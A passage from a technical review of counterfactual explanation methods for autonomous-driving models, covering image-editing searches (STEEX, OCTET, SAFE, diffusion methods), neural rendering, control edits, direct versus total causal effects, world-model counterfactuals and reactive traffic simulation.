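STEEX divides the image into 20 kinds of region, such as road, car, building and traffic light, and gives each kind its own code for appearance. The outlines of the regions stay fixed, so STEEX can turn a traffic light green or switch off a car's brake lights, but it can't move or remove the car.

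STEEX explained a classifier that received one image from a front camera and chose between "move forward" and "stop or slow down". It flipped the classifier's decision in more than 99.5% of cases. Jacob and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of the altered images with those of the originals. Lower scores are better. STEEX scored 58.8, against 141.6 for an older method. It scored 21.9 and 26.8 on high-quality face portraits, which gives an idea of how much harder street scenes are to alter realistically.

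In one scene, STEEX changed the classifier's decision from "stop" to "move forward" by turning the traffic light green and switching off the brake lights of the car ahead. It wasn't clear whether both changes were necessary, so Jacob and colleagues repeated the search with only the traffic light free to change. The decision still flipped, although a stopped car was blocking the road. When they allowed only buildings to change, green or red gleams on the facades were sometimes enough to flip the decision. Both results reveal weaknesses in the classifier. But the search was designed to find such weaknesses, so the gleams don't show how often facades affect its decisions on ordinary streets.

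*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes positions editable as well. Its generator represents a scene as 40 "blobs", each with a position, size, shape, angle and separate appearance code. The generator learns without labels which blob goes with which object. A blob disappears when its size falls to zero or below, so the search can also add and remove objects. The distance loss favours changing a few blobs over changing all of them slightly.

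OCTET explained two kinds of network, neither of which plans a path. One was a classifier with separate outputs for whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. In one scene its output for "stop" was negative even though the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on. According to the search, that output would have changed if the car had been closer and its lights clearer. The other network marked which parts of the image were drivable road. Zemni and colleagues drew the output they wanted by hand, for example with an extra lane marked as drivable, and searched for a scene that would produce it. The network marked a lane beyond a broken white line as drivable, but not one beyond a double yellow line.

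Zemni and colleagues also tested whether such images help people. They trained a "turn right" classifier with a deliberate flaw, so that a car on the left could affect its decision. Forty people looked at scenes and the classifier's decisions, and half of them also saw OCTET's altered images. All forty then predicted the classifier's decisions on new scenes. The group that saw altered images got 70% right, while the control group got 52.5%, barely better than guessing. When asked what they had understood about the classifier, 65% of the first group and nobody in the control group used the word "left", which counted as finding the flaw. Looking for one word is a crude test, but the gap is large. Still, about a third of the people who saw the altered images missed the flaw, even though the images showed it.

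Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, objected that an engineer who chooses which regions may change can miss a smaller change elsewhere. They dropped the search over codes and trained a generator to convert "stop" scenes into "go" scenes and back. It receives a saliency map $s$ of the classifier along with the image, and training penalises changes outside the salient area:

$$L_{\text{fuse}} = \lVert (x - x') \odot (1 - s) \rVert_1$$

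The penalty for changing a pixel is zero where the map is 1 and full where it is 0. (The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.) The classifier again chose between moving forward and stopping. SAFE flipped 93.8% of decisions, compared with 55.1% for a similar generator without the saliency map, so the map helped.

Using a saliency map to guide the generator also carries over the map's errors. If the map misses a region that matters, the generator learns to leave that region unchanged, and the explanation omits a cause. In one example, SAFE faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. The altered scene looks like one in which a car could go, but it doesn't show which of the three changes were needed to change the classifier's decision.

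Samadi and colleagues compared the three methods using the figures below. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images look, so a lower value here means a smaller change to the photograph.

| Method | What may change | Image size | Decisions flipped | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | Appearance of each kind of region | 512 × 256 | 97.3% | 61.35 | 0.451 |
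| OCTET | Position and appearance of objects | 512 × 256 | 96.1% | 54.95 | 0.422 |
| SAFE | Mostly salient pixels | 256 × 128 | 93.8% | 28.45 | 0.204 |

SAFE's images look twice as realistic in the table, but Samadi and colleagues took the other two rows from earlier publications, which used different classifiers and images with four times as many pixels, so the table doesn't show which method is best.

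### Diffusion models

Most newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by removing a little of it at a time. To alter a photograph, the computer adds enough noise to blur the details and then removes it again, adjusting each step towards the target decision. The adjustments come from the classifier, which was trained only on clean images and gives unreliable gradients on noisy ones. DiME, an influential method from 2022, avoids this problem by computing a clean image at every step. According to Oueslati and colleagues, it needs around 1,800 steps to produce a single explanation.

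*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the clean image in one step. This is much less accurate, so the method uses masks to confine the errors. On street scenes, only the 10% of pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive may change in the noisy image. In the visible image, only half of those pixels may change, plus a narrow margin. MaskDiME recomputes both masks at every step. In a speed test on faces, it was over 30 times faster than DiME.

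On the driving dataset that STEEX used, MaskDiME flipped every decision and had an FID of 3.19, compared with 58.8 for STEEX and 7.94 for DiME. Another method, ACE, which starts with an adversarial perturbation and uses a diffusion model to make it look natural, had an even lower FID of 1.02.

These figures exaggerate the progress. FID compares the altered photographs with the originals, so a method that changed nothing would score a perfect 0. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and also report a stricter version, which compares altered copies of half the photographs with the untouched other half. On this version, MaskDiME scores 7.85 and ACE 6.25. On a second, smaller set of driving scenes, the stricter version raises MaskDiME's score from 5.43 to 23.38, although part of that increase comes from comparing different streets. The newer images are probably much better than those from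 2022, but FID doesn't reliably measure the size of the improvement.

In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the process about three times faster again by keeping the noise at one fixed level and stopping as soon as the decision flips. They tested it on faces and chest X-rays. Oueslati and colleagues built named concepts into the generator, so that a user can switch each one on or off, and tested this on faces and other images.

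Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, instead penalise changes to spurious features, which go along with the right answer without determining it. They argue, for example, that an explanation that changes a traffic sign's shape tells people less than one that changes what is written on it. This makes sense for someone who wants to know what *should* change a decision, but it seems counterproductive for an engineer checking a driving model. If the model responds to the shape of the sign, or to a gleam on a facade, the engineer wants to find that fault, and the penalty steers the search away from it.

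### Edits for models that plan a path

All the searches on street scenes described above explained classifiers, except OCTET's search on drivable road, but the mathematics isn't limited to classifiers. For a planner, the decision loss could measure the distance between the planned path and a target path, but someone would have to draw the target, much as Zemni and colleagues drew lanes by hand. The search would also have to calculate gradients through the whole planner.

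In a simpler method already used with path planners, the researcher chooses the change and an image editor makes it from a written instruction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* uses the following steps to find out what a planner's internal features respond to.

1. A detector lists the objects in the front camera image.
2. A model that reads images and text proposes at most one change.
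3. The software checks the proposal against a fixed list of permitted edits.
4. A diffusion model redraws the image.
5. The planner runs again with the new image, while the car's past motion and its intended direction stay the same.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes altering a camera image as isolating the effect of a visual change, which holds only if the editor changed nothing else. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that a VLA's written reasons mention and compares the model's response with its response to a blank camera image. This is progress since 2022, when Zablocki and colleagues knew of no such work.

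However, image editors are unreliable. *SparseWAM* (2026) used one to remove the vehicle ahead or insert a pedestrian in images from the NAVSIM benchmark, and warns that such edits "can fail silently". The target may remain partly visible, or the editor may alter other road users or the road layout. Two people therefore inspected every image to check that the edit was complete, the rest of the scene and the viewpoint were unchanged, and the result looked like a photograph.

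Inspecting an edited image by eye catches obvious errors such as a half-erased van, but adversarial perturbations show that changes people can't see can still affect a model's output. An image editor that redraws the whole frame will probably also change pixels far from the target. There is no reason to expect these accidental changes to be as harmful as deliberately chosen ones, but the only way to be sure is to measure how the planner responds to them.

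### Several cameras, video and lidar

Realistic edits are also harder when a driving model receives more than a single front image. Many models receive images from several cameras, often over several moments, and some use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. To remove a cyclist who is passing the car, an engineer may have to edit images from two cameras in every frame for several seconds, and the road behind the cyclist has to look the same in all of them. The engineer also has to remove the cyclist's shadow and reflection in a shop window. In the lidar data, the engineer has to replace the points on the cyclist with points on the kerb and wall behind, which the laser would have reached if the cyclist weren't there. If any of these edits goes wrong, the model receives contradictory evidence about whether a cyclist is there.

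Neural reconstruction deals with much of this by rebuilding the scene in three dimensions. Software fits a model of the street to a recorded drive, then renders what each camera would have captured. Two common techniques are neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a network stores the colour and density of each point in space, and Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from many small, soft-edged blobs. Since every view comes from the same scene, the images are consistent across cameras and frames. If the software has modelled the cyclist as a separate object, the engineer can delete it once and re-render every view. SplatAD, a method based on Gaussian splatting, can render lidar data as well as images.

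Shadows and reflections are harder because a reconstruction reproduces the colours the camera recorded, and a dark patch on the road may be a shadow or dark asphalt. Unless the software models the light separately, it can delete the cyclist and leave the shadow behind. It also has to invent any surfaces that the cyclist hid throughout the recording.

Video generators take the opposite approach and synthesize nearly all of the footage. *RISE* (2026) uses one to produce a ten-second clip from a single recorded frame and a written description of an incident, with instructions to keep the viewpoint, road, background and initial traffic unchanged. This can produce incidents that no one recorded, but the clip makes a poor controlled comparison with the original drive because everything after the first frame may differ. A fairer comparison would use a second clip generated from the same frame without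 the incident.

Some generators instead accept a precise layout that gives every road user's position in every frame. *FlowSim* (2026) notes that most of these generators receive the positions frame by frame and have to infer which car in one frame is which in the next. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, generates camera and lidar data together, so it covers two of the requirements at once. A generated scene can be coherent, preserving the events of the recorded drive, and still not be realistic enough for a driving model to treat it as it treats real footage.

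### Rendered and real footage

Evidence on whether rendered images are realistic enough is mixed, partly because researchers have required different degrees of similarity to real images. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) tests end-to-end planners on dangerous scenes rendered by a NeRF, using only camera images. It reports that the gap between rendered and real images is small enough for the planners' perception components to keep working well. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) measured the gap on a large scale and found that perception networks perform worse on rendered images. The gap was larger where the images scored worse on FID and LPIPS, and image quality fell rapidly once the virtual car left the recorded car's path.

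These findings are compatible, since a planner can work well on rendered images in general and still do somewhat worse than on real ones. The loss of quality away from the recorded path matters less when explaining a single decision, because the ego vehicle can stay exactly where it was. It becomes serious when an engineer lets the altered scene play out and the car brakes or swerves.

*DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) rebuilt a real location as a rendered world, trained a driving policy and then ran it in the real place. It reports that performance in the rendered world is a valid indicator of performance in the real one. That is enough for choosing between two policies, but explaining why a car braked on a particular evening also requires the planner to produce nearly the same path from the rendered frame as from the recorded one. Average scores can hide large disagreements in individual scenes, as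 they did for MultiPath++.

*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* found that further training on rendered or similar images greatly narrowed the gap, both for detecting objects and for mapping the road, with little or no loss on real images. This is an attractive solution for testing cars, but it is a problem for explaining them because further training produces a different network. The retrained network may make the same decision as the original for different reasons, so an engineer can't rely on it to explain the original's decision.

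In *RAP*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that planners can be trained without photorealistic images, because driving depends on geometry and motion, not textures or lighting. They draw scenes from simple labelled shapes, which takes far less computation than neural rendering, and train the planner to produce similar internal features for a drawn scene and the matching real one. The planner ranked first on four major benchmarks.

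This is strong evidence that crude pictures can teach a planner to drive well. It also suggests a simple way to intervene, because deleting a pedestrian from a drawing is easy. But the method works only for a planner trained to treat drawings and photographs alike, and an engineer would still have to check that it does so in the scene at hand. A drawing without textures also can't reveal a response to textures. For example, drawings of plain boxes would not have exposed the flaw in the classifier that STEEX fooled with coloured gleams.

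FlowSim simulates a driving model's internal representation of a scene directly, without rendering images. It argues that even a beautiful rendering is of little use unless the model converts it into the same representation as the real scene. The simulation is specific to one trained model whose parameters stay fixed. This approach avoids the rendering gap, but the simulated representation can contain errors of its own, and the experiment no longer tests how the cameras contribute to the decision.

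### Control edits

Perfect realism isn't necessary if the engineer can measure how much the imperfections matter. The basic control is to process the scene in the same way without making the change. If $\tilde{x}$ is the rerendered original and $x'$ is the rendered scene without the pedestrian, the comparison to make is

$$f(\tilde{x}) \quad \text{against} \quad f(x')$$

Both images come from the same renderer, so a general blur or colour shift affects both. Comparing $f(x')$ with $f(x)$, the plan for the real photograph, would mix the pedestrian's effect with the renderer's.

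Researchers should subtract the plans themselves, not their distances from the original plan. Suppose that after three seconds the car is 30 m along the road in the original plan, 29 m in the plan for the rerendered scene, and 34 m in the plan without the pedestrian. Removing the pedestrian moved the car 5 m further, from 29 m to 34 m. Subtracting the distances from the original plan, 4 m for the removal and 1 m for the renderer, would give only 3 m.

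This control requires $f(\tilde{x})$ to be close to $f(x)$ to begin with. If the planner doesn't recognise the rendered pedestrian, erasing that pedestrian will change nothing, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the real one had no effect. Jacob and colleagues had noticed that STEEX slightly changed regions it was supposed to leave alone, because $G(z_0)$ reproduces the photograph only approximately. OCTET, by Zemni and colleagues, therefore requires the reproduced image to get the same decision as the original, and chooses the code partly by how well it preserves the classifier's internal features. For a planner, the equivalent would be a small ADE between the two plans, which is a stricter standard because a classifier can go from 99% sure to 51% sure without changing its decision.

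Rerendering doesn't reproduce the flaws that come from erasing something, such as the blurring that Li and colleagues suspected when they masked pedestrians. A suitable control is to erase something of similar size and distance that shouldn't matter, such as a litter bin, or to have the editor repaint a patch of empty pavement, preferably many times. If 20 such edits move the plan by 0.1 to 0.6 m and erasing the pedestrian moves it by 3 m, the pedestrian almost certainly mattered. A shift of only 0.5 m would be no evidence that the pedestrian mattered.

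The assumption that a control edit shouldn't matter to the model can be false, as Roelofs and colleagues found with supposedly irrelevant cars. A planner may, for example, use litter bins to locate the pavement. A large response to one control edit is therefore ambiguous. The engineer has to check whether the responses are large for all kinds of edit, which suggests the editor is causing them, or only for edits to bins.

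### Structured inputs

If the planner takes a list of objects or a drawn scene as input, deleting a pedestrian leaves no smudge or shadow, so no control for the renderer is needed. But editing this input doesn't explain perception. Suppose a car fails to brake for a woman in a dark coat at night. The engineer finds that she is missing from the logged list of objects, and that adding her makes the planner brake. This usefully places the fault in the detector rather than the planner, but it doesn't show whether the detector missed her because of the coat, the glare of a street lamp or the bicycle she was pushing. To find out, the engineer would have to change the coat in the camera image and run the detector again, with all the difficulties of realistic editing.

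An end-to-end model may not have a list of objects to inspect. Engineers can sometimes train an additional network to read objects out of the model's internal features, but the planner may not use those features in the same way. Without such a list, the camera images are the only input engineers can change, because experiments on structured inputs would explain a different planner.

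## Keeping the altered scene consistent

A realistic edit can still produce a scene that makes no sense. In the traffic-light example from Zablocki and colleagues, if an engineer changes only the light to red, cars still drive through it and pedestrians still wait on the kerb. Whether the engineer also has to simulate how the drivers and pedestrians would react depends on the question the engineer wants to answer.

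### Direct and total effects

The light, the pedestrians and the other cars all affect the ego vehicle's plan. The light also affects the pedestrians and the other cars, and drivers watch for pedestrians. If $L$ is the light, $P$ what the pedestrians do, $C$ what the other cars do and $Y$ the plan, the causal graph is

$$L \to P, \qquad L \to C, \qquad P \to C, \qquad (L, P, C) \to Y$$

and the structural causal model has one equation for each variable that reacts:

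$$P \leftarrow f_P(L, U_P), \qquad C \leftarrow f_C(L, P, U_C), \qquad Y \leftarrow f(L, P, C)$$

The background factors $U_P$ and $U_C$ cover everything else that matters, such as how impatient people are. The engineer has the driving model $f$ and can run it on any combination of inputs, but nobody has $f_P$ or $f_C$, which describe how people behave.

Let $P_g$ and $C_g$ be what the pedestrians and cars did at the green light, and $P_r$ and $C_r$ what they would have done at a red one. Then

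$$\text{direct effect} = f(\text{red}, P_g, C_g) - f(\text{green}, P_g, C_g)$$

$$\text{total effect} = f(\text{red}, P_r, C_r) - f(\text{green}, P_g, C_g)$$

Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 m from the stop line and approaching at 10 m/s, and the engineer records how far it plans to drive in the next five seconds.

| Light | Pedestrians and other cars | Planned distance |
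|---|---|---|
| Green | As recorded | 50 m |
| Red | As recorded | 35 m |
| Red | Reacting to a red light | 20 m |

The direct effect is −15 m and the total effect is −30 m. Changing only the light measures the direct effect, which shows how the model itself responds to the light. Here the response is too weak, because the car would slow down but still cross the stop line. The total effect shows what the car would have done if the light had been red, and calculating it requires $P_r$ and $C_r$.

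The direct effect is useful in its own right because it can reveal flaws that the total effect misses. A model that ignores traffic lights and follows other cars would also have a total effect of −30 m, because it stops when everyone else stops, but its direct effect would be 0. It would pass a test with consistent scenes and then run a red light on an empty road. The STEEX edit that turned only the traffic light green exposed a similar flaw because it left a stopped car blocking the road. In a consistent scene, that car would probably have driven off, and the flaw would have stayed hidden.

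However, the direct effect is only informative if the model still responds sensibly to such an odd scene. Traffic still moving through a red light is normal for a moment after the light changes. Over several seconds of video, it looks like a whole street ignoring the signal, which may be absent from the training data. One check is to repeat the edit at an empty junction, where the direct and total effects are the same because nobody else is there to react. If the model stops there but not in the busy scene, it can recognise a red light, and either the moving traffic or the oddness of the scene weakened its response.

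Researchers should at least state which effect they are measuring. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a set of test questions about driving scenes, does this by listing, for each intervention, which road users stay frozen and which must react.

### The trace in the car's own speed

The ego vehicle also reacts to its surroundings, and its reactions become part of the model's input. Suppose it is driving at 10 m/s when a pedestrian steps towards the road, and it brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds, slowing to 6 m/s. If an engineer erases the pedestrian from every camera image and runs the model again, the model still receives the recorded speeds, which show the car braking for a pedestrian who is no longer in the images.

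Even if the model responds perfectly to the empty road, the car still starts at 6 m/s. If it speeds up at 1 m/s² until it is back at 10 m/s, it covers 42 m in the next five seconds. If the pedestrian had never been there, the car would have started 4 m further along the road and covered 50 m in that time. The edit therefore misses 12 m of the pedestrian's effect. It could miss far more if the model has learned to keep braking whenever the car's speed has been falling. The plan would then barely change, and the engineer might conclude that the pedestrian had no effect.

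This is a serious problem because planners can rely heavily on the car's own motion. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that ego status alone was enough to achieve state-of-the-art planning scores on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, measured this reliance directly in Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA. They ran the model on 120 recorded clips, then removed or replaced one input at a time and measured how far the plan moved. Removing the motion history shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras. On another 120 clips of unusual events, such as road works and dense pedestrian traffic, the ratio was about 12. The cameras mattered much more for sideways movement.

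These ratios overstate the problem somewhat. Any planner needs the car's speed as an input, so removing it should change the plan a lot. Cercola and colleagues also looked at 273 recorded moments when a stationary object was 8 to 45 m ahead of the moving car. The distance the model planned to drive was correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the object (0.009). This is not strong evidence of a fault, because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and the car didn't need to brake for them.

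The better evidence comes from matched pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator. Both scenes in a pair had the same location, ego motion and history, but only one had an obstacle in the lane, 8 to 30 m ahead. The model's plans ran into the obstacle 58.1% of the time. This is a direct effect, because the history was held fixed. That also makes the scene slightly odd, since the history contains no earlier reaction to the obstacle. Human drivers rarely get into such situations, so the training data will contain few of them.

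Removing the trace requires going back to a moment before the obstacle could have had any effect and letting the model drive from there, so that its motion history results from its own decisions. Cercola and colleagues did this with simulations rebuilt from recorded drives, in which the car ahead either drove on or stopped. In 24 of these scenes, the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid the stopped car. The model slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the run in which the other car drove on, but it still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24. The odd history therefore can't fully explain the failures in CARLA.

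When the model drives, within a few seconds the ego vehicle is no longer where it was in the recording. The drivers around it would have noticed the difference, so their recorded behavior may no longer fit the scene.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Working out what those particular drivers would have done is a counterfactual question, for which Pearl gives a three-step procedure. Take the van from the earlier example, which was following the ego vehicle when it braked at a shadow. Suppose the ego vehicle braked at 4 m/s² and the van at 5 m/s², and that the van's braking $V$ depends on the ego vehicle's braking $B$ through

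$$V \leftarrow B + U$$

where $U$ is how much harder than average this driver brakes. How hard would the van have braked if the ego vehicle had braked at only 2 m/s²?

1. **Abduction** infers the background factors from what happened. Since 5 = 4 + $U$, this driver's $U$ is 1.
2. **Action** sets $B$ to 2 and leaves the other equation alone.
3. **Prediction** computes the outcome with the inferred $U$, which gives $V$ = 2 + 1 = 3 m/s².

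Without abduction, the best guess would be an average driver, with $U$ = 0, and the answer would be 2 m/s², which is correct for vans in general but not for this one.

Usually the evidence $e$ does not determine the background factors exactly. Abduction then produces a probability for each possible value $u$, and the answer is a weighted average:

$$P(Y_{x'} = y \mid e) = \sum_u P(u \mid e)\, P(Y_{x'} = y \mid u)$$

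The left side is the counterfactual probability from Pearl's third level, with $e$ standing for everything observed.

Nobody can list all the background factors of a street scene, so researchers increasingly use world models. These are generative models that predict future sensor data, usually video, from past data and a chosen action. Developers of several world models, including Vista and Drive-WM, have described their predictions as counterfactual. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that this description is wrong because the usual method skips abduction.

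Let $H$ be the recording up to the moment when the ego vehicle's path is to change, $F^+$ what the camera recorded after that moment, $a'$ the alternative path, and $w$ the full state of the world. The usual method, which Zhang and colleagues call direct prediction, gives the world model only $H$ and $a'$:

$$P(Y \mid H, a') = \sum_w P(w \mid H)\, P(Y \mid w, a')$$

The counterfactual also uses $F^+$ to work out which state of the world is likely:

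$$P(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^+) = \sum_w P(w \mid H, F^+)\, P(Y \mid w, a')$$

Suppose a red car pulls out of a side street half a second after $H$ ends. The red car would still have pulled out if the ego vehicle had accelerated instead of keeping its speed. A world model that receives only $H$ lacks this information and may generate a plausible video of an empty junction.

### Testing world models against a known answer

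On a real road, nobody can record the same second twice with different driving. In CARLA it is possible, so Zhang and colleagues built 186 test cases from 72 starting arrangements of the ego vehicle and one other vehicle. In 60 cases the other vehicle emerges from a side street, in 45 it cuts in, and in 81 it brakes ahead of the ego vehicle. They ran each case three times:

- with the original driving, which gives the recording;
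- with the ego vehicle accelerating, slowing or stopping instead, which gives the true counterfactual $P$;
- with the same changed driving but without the event, which gives a comparison video $U$. (These $P$ and $U$ are videos, not the pedestrians and background factors above.)

Each video has 15 shared frames followed by 10 frames to predict, at ten frames per second.

To score a prediction $\hat{Y}$, they measured its similarity $s$ to each of the two videos, using an existing network that summarises images. The difference is

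$$\Delta(\hat{Y}) = s(\hat{Y}, P) - s(\hat{Y}, U)$$

and they rescaled it so that the comparison video scores 0 and the true counterfactual scores 1:

$$\text{Rec}(\hat{Y}) = \frac{\Delta(\hat{Y}) - \Delta(U)}{\Delta(P) - \Delta(U)}$$

A recovered fraction of 0.5 means the prediction is equally similar to the videos with and without the event.

Their own method takes the missing evidence from the recorded continuation. It uses a depth network to estimate how far away each pixel is, which turns the frames into coloured points in space. It then redraws those points from where the camera would have been on the alternative path. The world model, whose parameters stay fixed, fills in whatever the original camera did not see. A last step restores recorded pixels that the world model has blurred.

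Zhang and colleagues tested two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, and computed the score with two image networks, DINOv2 and CLIP.

| World model | Image network | Direct prediction | With the recorded continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | DINOv2 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Vista | CLIP | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| DrivingWorld | DINOv2 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| DrivingWorld | CLIP | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All four scores for direct prediction are below 0.5, so on average the predicted videos looked more like the world where nothing happened. Direct prediction trailed the new method most when a vehicle emerged from a side street, scoring 0.23 to 0.29 against 0.67 to 0.75. Neither world model was trained on CARLA's graphics, which may have lowered the scores. But even a better-trained model would have no information about a car that has yet to pull out.

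Nearly all of the gain came from the redrawn pixels. Without the last two steps, the method already scored 0.65 to 0.68, and the world model mainly made the images cleaner. So the experiment strongly supports the diagnosis that direct prediction lacks evidence, but it doesn't show that world models can perform abduction themselves.

The recovered fraction is also a lenient measure. When Zhang and colleagues redrew frames from a different case with a similar event, the scores were still 0.58 to 0.64, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for the correct frames. The perceptual distance LPIPS changed much more, rising from 0.225 to 0.564 for Vista. A high recovered fraction therefore shows that the video contains the right kind of event, but both measures are needed to show that it is the right episode.

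The method's main limit is the length of time it can cover, because the other road users follow scripts and never respond to the ego vehicle. This is a reasonable simplification for the one-second predictions, since human drivers take about that long to react. Over longer periods the method would give wrong results, because a pedestrian, for example, would keep walking as recorded even if the ego vehicle's new behaviour would have made them stop.

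The method also changes only what the ego vehicle does, whereas someone explaining a decision usually changes the light or a pedestrian. Such changes make the recorded continuation harder to use, because footage of cars driving through on green doesn't show where they would have been at a red light. The footage still contains clues about how fast those drivers like to go, but redrawing pixels can't separate those clues from the movements that depended on the green light.

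### Simulating how others react

The simplest traffic simulation replays the recorded paths of the other road users. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the car behind drives through it. In a reactive simulation, a model adjusts each road user's behaviour as the scene changes. The earliest such models followed hand-written rules, such as keeping a distance from the car ahead, while newer ones learn from recorded traffic.

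Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, use a learned simulation to ask how a safe scene could have become dangerous. They look for the one road user whose behaviour is keeping the scene safe, such as a driver who gives way, and change only that road user's path. When two paths cross, the score for choosing this road user is

$$s = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{\Delta t + 0.5}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed in metres per second and $\Delta t$ is the estimated gap in seconds between the two arrivals at the crossing point. At a relative speed of 10 m/s, a gap of half a second gives a score of 10 and a gap of 4.5 seconds gives a score of 2.

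A diffusion model then generates paths for every road user, in a top-down view without camera images. At each denoising step, the method pulls the chosen road user towards the crossing point and narrows the gap between the arrivals. It doesn't steer anyone else. After each stretch of driving, the simulation feeds the new positions back into the diffusion model, so the other road users can respond to the changes.

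Jing and colleagues tested this on 100 scenes from nuScenes. In simulations of 8 to 10 seconds, the chosen road user collided with the ego vehicle in 22.7% of scenes, compared with 12.3% for CCDiff, an earlier simulator that they treat as the strongest competitor. The simulated paths were also closer to the recorded ones, with an average distance (again an ADE) of 1.88 against 2.09 for CCDiff. STRIVE, another earlier method, produced collisions in 15.3% of scenes but had a higher ADE of 2.72.

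This is a clear improvement for generating dangerous test scenes, but it is weaker evidence that the other road users react as real people would. Jing and colleagues measure realism by closeness to the recording, but a road user who ought to react should depart from the recording. A simulation in which everybody ignored the dangerous driver could therefore score well. They also ran each scene 16 times and kept the most dangerous result, for their own method and for the others, so the 22.7% is not the probability that a collision would have happened.

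Despite its name, CounterScene's output is closer to Pearl's second level than his third. The simulation starts from three seconds of recorded history and then generates the scene based on what traffic usually does. It doesn't use the later part of the recording to infer how cautious each driver was. The same is true of any simulator that starts from a short history and then runs on its own.

A learned simulator may also have learned the wrong causes. At a signalled junction, cars stop and pedestrians start to cross at about the same time because both are responding to the light. If an engineer makes the cars stop but leaves the light unchanged, a simulator that has learned the correlation may make the pedestrians cross, while real pedestrians would probably keep waiting. More recordings of ordinary traffic won't necessarily fix this, given the result that Bareinboim and colleagues proved.

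Generated video has the same difficulty with reactions, as well as problems with image quality. *TrafficImag* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with footage from fixed roadside cameras at two sites. An image editor removed or inserted a road user, and a video generator then continued the scene for eight seconds. Human raters checked whether the starting image was right, whether the main road user took the intended route, whether road users gave way in the right order, and whether unrelated traffic stayed as it was.

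With a plain written prompt, Seedance 2.0, the best of three generators, passed all four checks in 23.3% of videos. This rose to 55.0% when it also received the edited starting image and a detailed plan of who should go where and when. The plan helped because road users gave way correctly more often, in 71.7% of videos with all the instructions compared with 40.0% with the edited image alone. Much of the consistency therefore came from telling the generator how road users should react, so whoever writes the instructions must already know this.

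The success rates come from only 20 scenarios, repeated three times each. Li, Wang and colleagues also point out that the videos with and without the intervention can both look plausible even if the other road users behave identically in each, so an engineer has to compare the two to see whether anyone reacted.

### Learning the causal graph from recordings

*Causal Discovery in Physical Systems from Videos* (Li, Torralba and colleagues, 2020) presented the method that gave Zablocki and colleagues hope in 2022 of learning causal structure from video. One network finds key points in the images and tracks them, another infers which points are connected and how, and a third predicts their movement from those connections. The networks are trained without being given the true connections.

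The main test used five coloured balls on a plane. Each pair was joined by an invisible spring, joined by an invisible rod, or not joined at all, with equal probability. The more frames the method received, the more accurately it identified the connections. It could also predict what would happen if a connection changed. To test this, the researchers changed an inferred connection and compared the predicted movement with a simulator in which they had made the same change. The method also worked with three to seven balls after training with five, and a version for fabrics handled shirts, trousers and towels.

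Li, Torralba and colleagues called this an initial step, and traffic differs from the balls in important ways. Their method assumes that the connections stay the same throughout an episode, but a driver stops being affected by the car ahead as soon as one of them turns off. Most cars on a street also have no influence on most others. And drivers don't follow a single law as springs do, so one who sees an amber light may brake or accelerate.

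Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, tried to find causal links in real driving data, using recorded vehicle paths from German motorways rather than raw video. Each of their 3,396 scenes contained one car following another and a third car in a different lane. The only correct causal link in each scene was from the leading car to the one following it.

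One way to test whether a leading vehicle's decision explains a following vehicle's is to simulate four versions of a scene, one for each combination of the two vehicles changing speed or not. If the follower crashes only in the version where the leader slows down and the follower doesn't, the leader's decision explains the follower's, because the follower had to slow down to avoid a crash.

Howard and Kunze's best version reached an F1 score of 0.649, where 1 means finding every link and no false ones. This was about 0.2 better than the best method that uses only patterns in the recorded movements, which was itself about 0.2 better than guessing. This is progress, but the traffic scene was about as simple as possible, and many answers were still wrong. The method also depends on a simulator and on an assumption about what drivers want, in this case to avoid collisions. Howard and Kunze therefore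 had to supply part of the knowledge about drivers that Zablocki and colleagues had hoped to learn.

Later work has made progress on separate parts of the problem. Howard (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*, noted that causal models had found little use in self-driving cars and extended them so that the number of interacting vehicles can change over time. Li and Ortiz (2026), in *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)*, learned a causal graph from annotated dashcam footage, but its variables are things like weather, time of day and traffic density, so an engineer couldn't use it to work out whether the woman at the kerb would have stepped out. They estimated, for example, that rain slightly reduces traffic density at urban junctions during peak hours. They treat such results as hypotheses, since the footage doesn't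 show important factors such as drivers' intentions.

So the hope of 2022 has mostly not come true. Learned simulators have taken over much of the causal graph's intended role, and they predict reactions without first working out who affects whom. CounterScene does include a "causal interaction graph", but this is a network component that weighs pairs of road users by features such as their distance and time to collision. Nobody has checked its connections against experiments on real drivers, and doing so would be very hard.

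### When several continuations are possible

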